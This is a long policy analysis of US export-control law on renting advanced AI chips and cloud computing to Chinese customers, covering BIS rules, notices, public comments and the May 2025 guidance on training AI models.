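| Missiles, including some drones and space rockets | Country Group D:4 (missile concerns) and Cuba | As above |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Worldwide | As above |
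| Whole plants that make certain ingredients for chemical weapons | Countries outside the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on such goods | As above |
| Military-intelligence uses and users | China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, and countries that the US embargoes or lists as supporters of terrorism | Presumption of denial |

Every row of the table covers China. The restriction on the weapons themselves covers every stage from design and development to maintenance and repair, so a computer simulation at the design stage is enough to trigger it.

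The weapons entries restrict support for particular uses, so if a company builds both missiles and buses, an American who helps only with the buses may not be supporting a listed use. The intelligence entry also restricts support for particular users, so it covers any service that benefits a military-intelligence organization, even ordinary office computing. The restriction on users is easier for a cloud provider to follow, because the provider can usually find out who its customer is more easily than what the customer's programs do.

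"Military intelligence" covers the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of a country's armed forces or national guard, but not civilian spy agencies or the rest of the armed forces. An American provider could rent chips to a Chinese army logistics unit without violating § 744.6, as long as the work had no link to the listed weapons or to military intelligence. The provider could still violate other US laws, such as the State Department's controls on military services or the Treasury's sanctions.

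Section 744.6 requires a BIS license only where no other federal agency already requires one or prohibits the activity. For a customer in Iran, Treasury sanctions will usually apply instead. China isn't under a comprehensive embargo of that kind, so § 744.6 covers more activity there.

### Which rentals need a license

China's National University of Defense Technology is probably the clearest case of a customer that an American provider should refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the university on the Entity List in 2015 and repeated in October 2022 that its Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers were believed to be used for nuclear explosive work. A provider that rented the university a large cluster for physics simulations would find it hard to deny knowing of a high probability that the work would benefit a weapons program. The Entity List alone wouldn't settle whether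 the provider should refuse, because it restricts the supply of items.

A provider that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company to train a video recommendation model needs no license under § 744.6, even if it knows who the customer is and what the model will do, because recommending videos isn't on the list. The same goes for renting to banks, game studios and most companies that develop AI. A customer's general connection with the Chinese military doesn't trigger the license requirement unless the provider knows of a link to the listed weapons or to military intelligence.

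Many customers fall between these cases because the provider knows little about them. BIS can then notify a US person that an activity requires a license because it "could involve" support for a listed use. Exporters call this an "is informed" notice. Once notified, the person needs a license even without knowing of any weapons program.

BIS can address a notice to one person or publish one for everybody. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give an individual notice. If the notice is oral, BIS must follow it with a written one within two working days. In principle, BIS could order an American cloud provider to get a license before serving one named customer. A provider with the relevant knowledge needs a license even without a notice.

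### The October 2022 notice on chipmaking

BIS used this power on a much larger scale in October 2022, when it published a notice to all US persons about chipmaking in China, effective October 12. BIS's reason was that, under military-civil fusion, an engineer who helped a commercial chip factory might have no way to learn that some of its chips would go into missiles.

BIS reasoned that helping a factory make advanced chips could support weapons development, because these chips process data faster and more efficiently, which helps designers model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. The restrictions now applied if a US person knew that a factory in China made advanced chips, as measured by the thresholds in § 744.23, even if the person didn't know where the chips went.

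The notice covered shipping or transferring items that aren't subject to the EAR, facilitating those movements, and servicing such items. It applied in three situations:

- The US person knows that the item will help to develop or produce chips at a factory that makes advanced ones.
- The item is of a type that the EAR lists for chipmaking, such as equipment or materials, and the US person knows that it will help a factory to make chips but can't tell whether they are advanced.
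- The item matches the EAR's descriptions of certain advanced chipmaking equipment, or of the related software or technology, whatever its use.

Section 744.23 already covered US-controlled goods for the factories, so the notice extended coverage to foreign goods and Americans' work on them. BIS expected its provision on known advanced factories to result in five additional license applications a year.

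In the same rule, BIS wrote that it intended to use controls on both items and US persons to limit China's development of AI and supercomputers. But the notice covered only chipmaking and did not mention running a supercomputer, training an AI model or renting out computing power. An American who maintained the software on a Chinese supercomputer needed a license under § 744.6 only if they knew that the machine served one of the listed uses.

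The notice probably doesn't cover renting simulation capacity to a chip factory either, even though the factory may use it to develop advanced chips. BIS left out the broadest part of the definition of support, the performance of any contract or service. The remaining parts concern items that someone ships, transfers or services. If an American provider runs its own servers in Singapore and a Shanghai factory logs in, no item goes to China, and the provider services nothing there.

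The notice's current text does refer to servicing "associated with any item, end use, or end user", which might suggest that serving the factory in any way is enough. But a later paragraph identifies the people bound by the notice as those who authorize or deliver shipments or who service items. The provider would have a compliance problem if it also sent the factory a simulation program, or if it knew that the chips were for missiles.

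### The October 2023 revision

The notice left it unclear whether the restrictions covered Americans whose work was only loosely connected with chipmaking. BIS had issued guidance on this, and in October 2023 it added the guidance to the regulations, effective November 17. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the revision as an effort to better focus the restrictions. BIS wanted to stop US companies from supporting advanced Chinese chipmaking without causing unintended harm elsewhere.

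The eCFR text, which includes the revision and some later amendments, is narrower than the notice. It covers people who authorize a shipment, deliver the goods or service them. A clerk who arranges transport or prepares financial documents doesn't need a license, and neither does someone who only carries out another person's decision to approve a shipment. The parts about chip factories apply only if the factory belongs to a company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country or has an ultimate parent there, so they don't cover a South Korean company's factory in China.

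The most important exclusion covers Americans whose employer has its headquarters in the United States or in a country in Group A:5 or A:6, which cooperate closely with the United States on export controls. They may do work that the notice would otherwise restrict, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of the employer. Japan and the Netherlands, both home to important makers of chip equipment, are in Group A:5. An American engineer at a Dutch company can therefore service the company's machines in a Shanghai factory without a license from BIS, but an American employed by the factory can't.

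Whether the exclusion applies depends on the employer for each piece of work. BIS gives the example of a freelancer who works for one company in a partner country and another elsewhere. The freelancer needs a license only for the second company's restricted work. The exclusion covers only individuals, so an American equipment maker remains bound as a company even though its employees no longer need their own licenses.

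None of this affects the general prohibition. If the engineer at the Dutch company learns that the factory's chips are for a nuclear weapon, the general prohibition applies despite the exclusion, which covers only the chipmaking notice.

BIS thus gave up some control over individual Americans and relied on their employers' governments to regulate their work. A similar exclusion in a cloud computing rule would let an American engineer help a partner country's cloud company serve customers that an American company could not.

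### What ECRA lets BIS control

BIS can't add any activity it likes to § 744.6. Under section 1753 of ECRA, as Congress passed it in 2018, the President must control US persons' activities that relate to specific:

- nuclear explosive devices;
- missiles;
- chemical or biological weapons;
- whole plants for making chemical weapons ingredients;
- foreign maritime nuclear projects;
- foreign military intelligence services.

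Section 1754 of ECRA directs the Secretary of Commerce to require licenses for these activities, whether or not they involve an item subject to the EAR. Its list omits military intelligence, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added military intelligence to § 744.6 in 2021, it relied on a clause in the same section that allows "any other action as necessary to carry out this subchapter". BIS reasoned that carrying out the statute included controlling everything on the list in section 1753.

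Congress widened the list in the annual defense act of December 2022, two months after the chipmaking notice, by replacing "foreign military intelligence services" with "specific foreign military, security, or intelligence services". BIS could now restrict US persons' work for a country's entire armed forces, its police and its civilian intelligence agencies. The work only has to relate to one of these services, even if it doesn't involve a weapon. Congress added nothing about chips, AI or cloud computing.

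### The July 2024 proposals

On July 25, 2024, BIS proposed two rules that would use the wider power, one covering military and intelligence customers and the other covering foreign security services such as national police. The second rule's title refers to crime controls and US persons, according to Covington's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and State Issue Proposed Rules* (2024).

The rule on military and intelligence customers would have restricted US persons' support for:

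- **Military end users** of D:5 countries and Macau. These would include armed forces, mercenaries and irregular forces, but not organizations that merely assist them, unless BIS had named the organization on the Entity List for this purpose.
- **Military production.** An example from BIS is helping an electronics company to develop chips that a D:5 country's armed forces have ordered. The State Department would continue to regulate services directly related to weapons on its own list.
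- **Intelligence end users** of 45 countries. These would include civilian agencies and private companies that perform intelligence work for them. The countries include China and Russia, but also Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to exclude purely administrative services, activities relating to published information, certain work for the US government, and, for these new restrictions, the routine business of shipping companies. It did not exclude computing, and its examples of support for an intelligence end user included information technology services for "ordinary business activities", so an American cloud company would have needed a license to host an intelligence agency's payroll.

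The proposal would have most clearly affected AI chip rentals to armed forces. A Chinese army unit would have needed a BIS license to rent chips from an American provider for any purpose, even logistics, and BIS proposed a presumption of denial for China. The proposal would also have covered a private company that used AI to sort intercepted messages for a spy agency, since BIS listed processing and analysis among intelligence functions. It would not have covered a company like ByteDance training a model for its own products, unless the company also did military or intelligence work of this kind.

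BIS has not adopted the military and intelligence proposal. On August 13, 2026, the eCFR still limited that part of § 744.6 to military intelligence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* reports that a 2025 regulatory agenda listed the rule as a proposed rule with a target date of August 2025. The firm's separate summary, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, also lists it as proposed. The rule doesn't seem urgent, since the three important BIS rules named in the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 concern AI exports, copper tariffs and drones.

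The security proposal may be in a worse position. The 2025 agenda listed a rule on crime-control items as withdrawn. That rule might be the security proposal, although the agenda entry mentions only changes to a list of goods. In November 2026 BIS gave its new control on data centers the number § 744.24, which the 2024 proposal had reserved for intelligence end users. None of the main changes Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule concerns § 744.6.

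### Could BIS have covered cloud services generally?

If BIS could use its October 2022 notice to require a license for servicing a machine because the machine makes chips that might help to design a missile, perhaps it could also have required one for renting the computers themselves to Chinese companies. By this argument, BIS had the power to close much of the cloud gap in 2022 and chose not to use it.

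The text supports the argument. A notice requires only that an activity "could involve" support, and support includes services. BIS had already found that Chinese organizations used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons. Chipmaking equipment contributes to a weapon only after a factory uses it to make chips, the chips go into a computer, and the computer runs a simulation. A rented computer can run the simulation directly. If the equipment's link to weapons satisfies the statute, it is hard to see why the rented computer's more direct link wouldn't.

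BIS would also have faced few procedural obstacles. It can issue a notice by amending the EAR, as it did for chipmaking, without first asking for public comment. ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court.

A given rental may be less likely to support a nuclear weapon than a given advanced chip factory in China, even though the rental is fewer steps removed from the weapons calculation. The factory can send its chips to a weapons laboratory without anyone outside China knowing. A rented computer stays with the provider, so weapons designers would hesitate to use it for secret work.

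The breadth of a general cloud notice would be even harder to defend. The chipmaking notice covered a few factories that made a product BIS considered important for weapons, while a cloud notice would cover online shops, hospitals and film studios as well as laboratories. BIS would have to argue that renting computing to any of these customers could involve support for the weapons or services named in ECRA, and for most of them the connection would be very weak. The clause allowing "any other action" doesn't solve this problem, because the action must carry out the statute. BIS used the clause in 2021 for military intelligence, which Congress had already named.

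Later events also favor a narrow reading, though not decisively. Congress passed a law when it wanted to extend the list to armed forces and police, and the House has since passed a separate bill on remote access. Legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already has, so neither step proves that BIS lacked it. The government's standard for interpreting statutes has also become stricter. As the Department of Commerce notes, Executive Order 14219 directs agencies to rescind unlawful regulations that rest on anything other than the "best reading" of a statute. A reading that treats renting servers to a film studio as support for nuclear weapons would be unlikely to meet that standard.

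A narrower notice would have been much easier to justify. BIS could have told US persons they needed a license to rent supercomputer-scale capacity to organizations it had already linked to weapons design, or to run physics simulations for Chinese aerospace institutes. From December 2022, BIS could also have required licenses for renting chips to the Chinese armed forces, as it later proposed.

Training AI models is a harder case than either of these. The customer can download the finished model and give it to the army, so the provider's control over the machine offers less protection. BIS would still have to connect the model to a listed weapon or service, and most models have no obvious connection to one. In May 2025, however, BIS took the view that some training could require a license under § 744.6.

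Even a lawful notice covering all cloud services would have bound only US persons. ByteDance could still have rented chips from Aolani, and American providers would have lost Chinese customers to foreign competitors running the same Nvidia hardware. BIS needed a control on the chips to bind a foreign data center.

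## The October 2023 rule and its question about cloud access

Under the October 2022 rule, a seller needed a license to send an advanced AI chip to China. A Chinese company could therefore buy chips for a data center in another country and use them from home. BIS closed this route in the rule it released on October 17, 2023. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a non-Chinese owner, and BIS asked the public what to do about that.

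### The headquarters test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the headquarters test to § 744.23. A seller now needs a license to send advanced chips, or computers that contain them, even to a country like Germany if it knows they are destined for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent such companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and continuing to train AI models on them. Sellers can use a license exception called NAC for some less powerful chips, so the test matters most for data-center chips like the H100.

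Sellers need a license to export chips to some countries, whoever the buyer is. The 2023 rule extended this item-based control, which had applied to China and Macau, to all of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from close US partners. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise concerns about national security and missile technology. CSET (2024) pointed out in its reply to BIS that the rule covered Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but not India. For countries that are only in D:1 or D:4, BIS generally presumes that it will approve an application, but it presumes denial if the buyer meets the headquarters test. BIS would therefore be likely to approve chips for an Emirati company's data center in Abu Dhabi but refuse them for a Chinese company's data center there.

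Suppose a cloud company headquartered in Hangzhou wants 2,000 H100s for a data center in Frankfurt. Before November 17, 2023, the chip controls didn't require a license, because the chips were going to Germany. Since then, a distributor has needed one if it knows who the buyer is. Ordering through a German subsidiary wouldn't avoid this, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is still in Hangzhou.

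Now suppose a German company buys the 2,000 chips, installs them in the same building and rents all of them to the Hangzhou company. The buyer has its headquarters in Germany, so the distributor needs no license under the test. The rental isn't an export, according to the position BIS had held since 2009. The Hangzhou company gets the same computing power, although it pays the German company's margin and the German company can cut off its access.

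BIS described the target of the October 2023 rule as a Chinese cloud or data server provider operating outside China, and it treated rentals from other providers as an open problem. CSET, like Heim and Egan, understood the rule not to cover such rentals. One could still argue that the Hangzhou company is the real end user in the second case, especially if the German company bought the chips just for this customer. The foreign direct product rule gives this argument some support, because BIS extended it to chips "to or for" a company that meets the headquarters test, and a note lists end users among the parties that count.

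### What counts as a headquarters

BIS didn't define "headquartered" in the rule and instead asked for comments on the definition. *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2024) asked whether BIS meant a simple test, such as the place of incorporation, or a broader look at a company's connections with a country. The choice could determine whether the control works, because a test based only on incorporation would miss several large Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba, whose parent companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

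Exporters wanted a test they could apply without an investigation. SIIA's *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2024) proposed counting only companies in which a D:5 company holds a majority, with separate guidance on holding companies. The US-China Business Council (USCBC) complained that private companies rarely publish detailed ownership information, and asked BIS for an updated list of the companies that meet the test. These requests make sense for compliance officers, but buyers can also use a precise definition to work out how to avoid it. Under SIIA's version, a Chinese investor could reduce its stake in an overseas data center company to 49 percent and keep much of its influence.

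### What BIS asked about cloud computing

BIS ended the explanatory part of the rule with seven questions for the public. In Question 1, it asked what additional regulations or other requirements might be warranted where customers use an IaaS provider to develop "large dual-use AI foundation models with potential capabilities of concern". A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. BIS also asked providers whether they could feasibly comply, how they would recognize a customer developing such a model, and how BIS could address its concern with the least disruption to their business.

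In the question, BIS calls this a "national security concern relating to AI" and doesn't elaborate. In the introduction to the rule, it wrote that advanced models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also wrote that China wanted to use such models to overtake the US military.

BIS also pointed to question 1 when it replied to the commenter who had warned about Chinese users renting machines abroad, but the question doesn't mention China. CSET concluded that BIS had two aims: keeping Chinese organizations from using controlled chips through the cloud, and monitoring the development of powerful models by anyone. These aims call for different rules, because the first mainly requires a provider to know who its customer is, and the second requires it to know what the customer is making. A British company training a very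 large model would matter only for the second aim, while a Chinese company renting 500 chips to train a small one might matter only for the first.

BIS left most of the important terms undefined. It suggested that a threshold could depend on a model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the computing power used in training or the amount of training data, but gave no figures. CSET knew of no standard definition of "capabilities of concern". President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a dual-use foundation model, but he signed it on October 30, almost two weeks after BIS released its question.

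BIS also put "developing" and "producing" in quotation marks, which in the EAR signal defined terms. The definitions suit manufactured goods, where development means the stages before serial production. Training a model is presumably development, but it's hard to say what producing one would be. BIS didn't mention companies that rent chips to run a finished model. It also didn't specify whether it meant American or foreign providers.

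In its reply to the commenter on the 2022 rule, BIS neither reaffirmed nor withdrew its 2009 and 2011 opinions on cloud computing. BIS separately asked whether ordinary commercial data centers would increasingly meet its definition of a supercomputer, and how it could focus the supercomputer control on machines that support foreign governments.

Comments were originally due on December 18, 2023. In November the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, asked for another month (NFTC 2023). BIS agreed in December and moved the deadline to January 17, 2024 (BIS 2023). The rule's docket (BIS 2023) held 41 comments by mid-February. They covered the entire rule, and many organizations wrote more about chips than about cloud services.

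### The case for leaving rentals alone

CSET advised BIS not to restrict US companies from renting to Chinese customers. One reason was that the problem seemed small. CSET found limited public evidence that organizations in China were training frontier models on foreign clouds, and suggested two explanations:

- **Chinese data law.** A company needs a security review before it sends "important data" abroad. The authorities hadn't clearly defined the term, but organizations doing military or intelligence work would seldom be able to export their data.
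- **The limited advantage of going abroad.** The chips available in China were not yet so far behind that training elsewhere would save a great deal of time and money.

CSET also thought the headquarters test had dealt with the most worrying route, Chinese-owned clouds outside China. It expected Chinese customers to prefer a Chinese provider for sensitive data, and Chinese regulators to be more relaxed about such transfers.

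CSET considered the problem small, but said demand for foreign clouds might grow if American chips pulled further ahead of those in China. ByteDance's plan to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia suggests that demand did grow, at least among companies whose data isn't politically sensitive. So although it made sense to wait in January 2024 because the problem was small, that is now a weak reason to do nothing.

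The argument that foreign providers would replace American ones has held up better. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had roughly two-thirds of the cloud market in early 2023, so few competitors could have taken over a large Chinese customer in the short term. CSET's example of a future competitor was Yotta, an Indian company that had ordered 16,000 H100s for delivery by July 2024 and planned to order as many again by March 2025. Sellers needed no license to send the chips to India, and a restriction on US persons wouldn't bind Yotta. If a foreign provider had Americans on its China sales team, it could move them to other work. Such a restriction might therefore have shifted the business abroad without much reducing the computing power that Chinese companies could rent.

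CSET saw two more drawbacks to a restriction. Chinese developers who lost access to foreign clouds might turn to Chinese chips, which would give chip designers in China more users, and through them more experience and better software. The United States would also lose information about Chinese AI development that American providers could otherwise report. That loss can't have been large if few Chinese customers were using American clouds, and CSET accepted that both the drawbacks and the benefits of a restriction would be small at first.

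If BIS decided to act anyway, CSET thought the agency would need to use the US-person control. BIS could stop US persons from renting controlled chips to anyone in China, or from renting any chips to organizations on the Entity List or a similar list of military end users. Both options would depend on providers' ability to detect customers who hide their location or identity.

### What the cloud and software industry wanted

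The trade associations that answered BIS represent companies that have a commercial interest in selling to as many customers as possible. Their arguments may still be right, and some of those arguments overlap with CSET's.

BSA (2023), a software association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, urged BIS to reaffirm its earlier opinions on cloud computing. It strongly opposed a ban on remote access for an entire country, warning that Chinese users and multinational companies would switch to Chinese providers. But it wrote that more controls might be warranted when military end users or organizations on the Entity List use advanced AI chips for military purposes. It asked BIS to name the organizations so that providers wouldn't have to guess.

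BSA also worried about scope. Many businesses use sales, accounting or personnel software that runs in the cloud and now includes some AI. Customers may train small models with it, for example to predict which sales will succeed, but BSA said they don't get enough computing power to train a foundation model. A rule about "cloud services" in general would cover all of this software. A rule limited to large quantities of advanced chips would avoid most of the problem.

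SIIA, which has over 400 member companies, thought existing measures covered BIS's question. Executive Order 14110 called for reports on foreign customers who train large models, and SIIA warned that overlapping rules would probably weaken US leadership and make it harder for American companies to do business abroad. The order does overlap with BIS's aim of monitoring powerful models, but much less with its aim of keeping controlled chips from Chinese organizations, because a provider can report a customer and continue to serve it.

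If BIS did impose restrictions, SIIA wanted them to apply equally to US and foreign providers. BIS would have to attach conditions to the chips to do that, a bigger intervention than a rule for American companies alone. SIIA also wanted customers to supply any information about their models, since the provider isn't the exporter and can't see what customers do. But a company training a model for the Chinese military would have no reason to tell BIS about it, and BIS would find it hard to check its account without the provider's help.

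USCBC asked for a formal study of the economic and strategic effects before any control on IaaS, enough time for public comment, and coordination with allies. Like BSA, it wanted any control to apply to a narrow, clearly defined set of organizations. Coordinating with allies would probably have taken years. SIA noted that even governments with similar lists of controlled goods hadn't adopted end-use controls like the American ones, and CSET thought allies would have to overhaul their export control laws to restrict cloud services.

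### Chips and rentals compared

Heim and Egan went further toward supporting controls than CSET or the trade associations. They recommended that BIS bar US providers from supplying organizations on the Entity List with computing power above a high threshold. They opposed a ban for all of China "at this stage", partly because they thought the government could impose one later if it needed to. Their reasoning rested on how renting a chip differs from selling one:

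| What a government may want to control | A chip that someone has bought | A chip that someone rents |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries have access | The seller controls the first destination but not later resale | The provider can refuse customers from particular countries, if it checks who they are |
| Who uses the chip | The seller can check the buyer only at the time of sale | The provider can check the customer's identity repeatedly |
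| What the chip is used for | Nobody can monitor or restrict this after the sale | The amount of computing gives a clue to the size and risk of the project |
| Changes of policy | The seller can't alter or stop the use | The provider can limit or end access at any time |

The entries for purchased chips describe the technology of 2023, and Heim and Egan thought future chips might have restrictions built into the hardware. In question 2, BIS asked about products with such restrictions, which would group up to, for example, 256 AI chips and limit communication outside the group to one gigabyte per second. Training a large model requires constant, fast communication among thousands of chips, so buyers could use such a product for small and medium projects but not the largest ones. BIS was willing to consider exempting these products from the entries for advanced chips and computers. A working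 design would also have reduced the cloud problem, because the limit would apply to whoever rented the chips.

For export control, the biggest advantage of renting is probably that the provider can end access, but this works only until the customer has finished training and downloaded the model. This weakens the case for waiting. Heim and Egan expected American companies to build the next generation of models first, so the US government would learn of any serious dangers early and could then restrict access for a whole country. By then, a Chinese customer might have trained a comparable model on rented chips. They would answer that providers should report very large customers in advance, which gives BIS a chance to step in before training is complete.

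### What a provider can see

SIIA told BIS that a control would fail if it relied on providers to know what models their customers were building. It said that providers generally have no access to customers' work, that the content is encrypted, and that customers treat their training data and methods as trade secrets. Heim and Egan agreed that providers shouldn't look at customers' code or data, and that some cloud services make it technically impossible to look. But they thought providers could recognize a very large training project without seeing the code or data.

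They started from the threshold in Executive Order 14110, which was $10^{26}$ operations for training one model. A provider can estimate how many chips this takes from

$$N = \frac{C}{u \times p \times t},$$

where $C$ is the total number of operations, $p$ is the peak speed of one chip, $u$ is the share of that speed that the customer achieves in practice, and $t$ is the time in seconds. Heim and Egan assumed that a customer gets 40 percent of an H100's peak 16-bit speed, about $989 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second, and trains for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. The customer then needs a little over 48,000 H100s. At $5 per chip per hour, the bill comes to about $350 million.

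A provider would notice such an order. Heim and Egan wrote that in 2023 a customer usually had to negotiate with the provider to get more than 512 AI chips, and that fewer than a dozen organizations trained models near the threshold. The chip-hours in billing records set an upper limit on how much training a customer could have done.

Running a finished model for users can take as much computing as training one, so the provider must also distinguish between the two. Heim and Egan suggested looking at network traffic. In training, thousands of chips exchange data in a regular pattern, and little leaves the cluster. A model that serves the public sends a steady stream of short answers to many addresses, with less traffic at night. The provider can measure these patterns without reading the messages. So providers can probably tell that someone is training a very large model, though SIIA was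 right that they can't easily tell whether the model is for weapons or for recommending videos.

Customers could try to stay under the threshold by splitting a project among several providers. Heim and Egan proposed that providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that could show when a customer near the threshold is also a heavy user elsewhere, without revealing the providers' full customer lists. They also wanted providers to identify each customer's ultimate owners, to catch shell companies, and to report total use by region every six months. CSET, which was less optimistic, agreed that computing power was probably the best available way to identify large models, but warned that developers were finding ways to train with less of it and to spread the work over several data centers.

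The threshold is so high that it excludes many rentals that might worry BIS. On the same assumptions, the 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt would take about four years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. The 36,000 B200s planned for Malaysia, each more than twice as fast as an H100, could do it in about 40 days. Heim and Egan's scheme would flag the Malaysian cluster if an American company ran it, but it wouldn't bind Aolani, and ByteDance would lose access only if it were on the Entity List. Heim and Egan acknowledged that their scheme wouldn't bind foreign providers and wanted the United States to persuade other countries with many data centers to adopt it.

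Some military uses need far less computing. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), by experts at a Washington think tank and others, noted that developers can train leading specialized models on tens or hundreds of controlled chips. Examples included models that classify images, write code and guide robots. BIS's concerns included target recognition and autonomous weapons, but question 1 focuses on large foundation models and doesn't fit these uses well. Still, a control on rentals might not make much difference to specialized models. The CNAS comment estimated that smugglers might bring thousands or tens of thousands of chips a year into China by 2025, far more than such a model requires. It asked BIS for an explicit strategy to align its controls on chips, supercomputers, cloud services and AI models.

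### What BIS did with the answers

BIS did not turn the answers to question 1 into a license requirement for rentals, but it was still interested in the problem when the comment period closed. According to ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Reuters in January 2024 that the government had to "think about closing down that avenue", referring to advanced chips in American cloud data centers.

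On January 29, 2024, twelve days after the deadline, BIS proposed a different kind of rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and executive orders of 2021 and 2023 instead of ECRA. US providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, as banks do, and keep records of their owners, means of payment and internet addresses. They would also have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. As a summary on JD Supra explains, the Commerce Secretary could impose conditions on accounts in countries linked to such activity, but providers wouldn't need a license for each customer. The proposal drew 522 submissions by the end of April, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed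 Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). CSET (2024) advised BIS to begin with customer identification and explain more clearly what the AI reports were for. BIS hadn't issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the AI reporting requirement.

The proposal would have given BIS much of the information that Heim and Egan wanted. It did not include their proposed ban on large rentals to organizations on the Entity List, and a Chinese company with an ordinary commercial project could have identified itself and kept renting. In September 2024, BIS (2024) proposed another reporting rule under the same executive order, this one on advanced AI models and computing clusters.

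BIS's July 2024 proposal on support for foreign armed forces came closer to restricting the customers that BSA had singled out, but BIS hasn't adopted it. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance on when training an AI model for a Chinese company could require a license under existing rules.

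## The May 2025 guidance on training AI models for Chinese companies

Before it issued guidance in May 2025, BIS had tried to regulate some training on rented chips by controlling exports of the trained model. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license to export the unpublished weights of AI models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Renting the chips still wasn't an export, but a customer who used them to train such a model and then sent its weights abroad would be exporting a controlled item.

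The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore added a red flag for cloud providers. It applied when a provider helped to train a controlled model for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the United States and 18 listed partners. Indian and Swiss customers would have triggered it as well as Chinese ones. BIS saw a substantial risk that the model's weights would be exported without a license and that the provider would have aided and abetted the violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for any necessary license or tell the customer to apply.

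National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes the May 2025 guidance as, in effect, a restriction on cloud providers. It would have been a fairly mild restriction, because a provider could often deal with the red flag by asking a question, and most rentals were far too small to produce a controlled model.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that the head of the agency instructed enforcement officials not to enforce it. The rule stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. BIS had used the rule to move the headquarters test for advanced chips to a different section of the EAR, so exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing that test too. BIS (2026) answered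 that it still enforced the test because the test was older than the rule.

### The three triggers

BIS published three guidance documents along with the announcement. The one that deals most directly with cloud computing is BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which is less than two pages long. It concerns the "catch-all" controls in part 744 of the EAR, which can require a license for any item or service because of what someone will use it for. BIS wrote that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and military-intelligence uses in D:5 countries and Macau. It listed three activities that may require a license:

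- **Supply:** exporting, reexporting or transferring chips to anyone, such as a foreign IaaS provider, knowing that the recipient will use them to train AI models for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
- **Transfer:** changing the end use or end user of chips that a provider or other party already has, with the same knowledge.
- **Support:** providing any support or performing any contract, service or employment as a US person, knowing that it will be used for such training or may assist it.

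The supply trigger covers sales that the headquarters test misses, such as a shipment of H100s to a German cloud company. The distributor may need a license if it knows, when it ships the chips, that the German company will train certain models for a customer in Hangzhou. The trigger probably covers weaker chips too, since the catch-all controls cover any item subject to the EAR and the policy statement's title includes "other commodities".

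The transfer trigger matters most for foreign providers, which aren't US persons and may have bought their chips years ago. But it's hard to tell what BIS meant by it. BIS wrote that the "transferee" will use the chips, which suggests that somebody receives them. That description fits if the German company hands its machines to another operator. But a new customer who only gets a login doesn't receive the chips, and BIS had treated such rentals as services since 2009. BIS could reply that the chips have a new end use once the data center starts training models for weapons, whoever owns them.

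The support trigger applies to the rental itself, but only if a US person is involved, such as an American provider or an American engineer who keeps a foreign provider's cluster running. BIS took the meaning of "support" from § 744.6.

### Training and the earlier opinions

In a footnote, BIS described training as giving a model "large quantities of data" while algorithms measure and improve the quality of its output. BIS copied this definition word for word from the introduction to the AI Diffusion Rule but left out the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Training a small model to classify images therefore counts as training under the guidance. It's less clear whether adjusting an existing model with a few thousand examples counts, because that may not be a large quantity of data.

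The policy statement doesn't cover running a finished model, because that isn't training. An American provider would still need a license to rent chips to a Chinese military-intelligence unit to run one, because § 744.6 restricts any service to such a unit.

BIS called the policy statement "an update to previous advisory opinions". It didn't name the opinions or withdraw its view that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR. BIS had warned US providers about missile work in 2009, and the support trigger extends that warning to AI training. If the transfer trigger covers ordinary rentals, it would be a bigger change, and one might have expected BIS to explain it.

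### Does a Chinese customer trigger a license by itself?

Training a model for a Chinese company doesn't by itself require a license. BIS introduced the three triggers by limiting them to cases where a supplier or provider knows that the model "will be used for a WMD or military-intelligence end use/user". Each trigger also requires the supplier or provider to know that the training is for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

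Readers could easily miss the weapons condition. The support trigger, read on its own, doesn't mention weapons. Neither does a later part of the policy statement, where BIS lists training for Chinese parties among the activities that may require a license. A summary in Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* also omits the condition when it warns of enforcement over training by or for parties headquartered in China.

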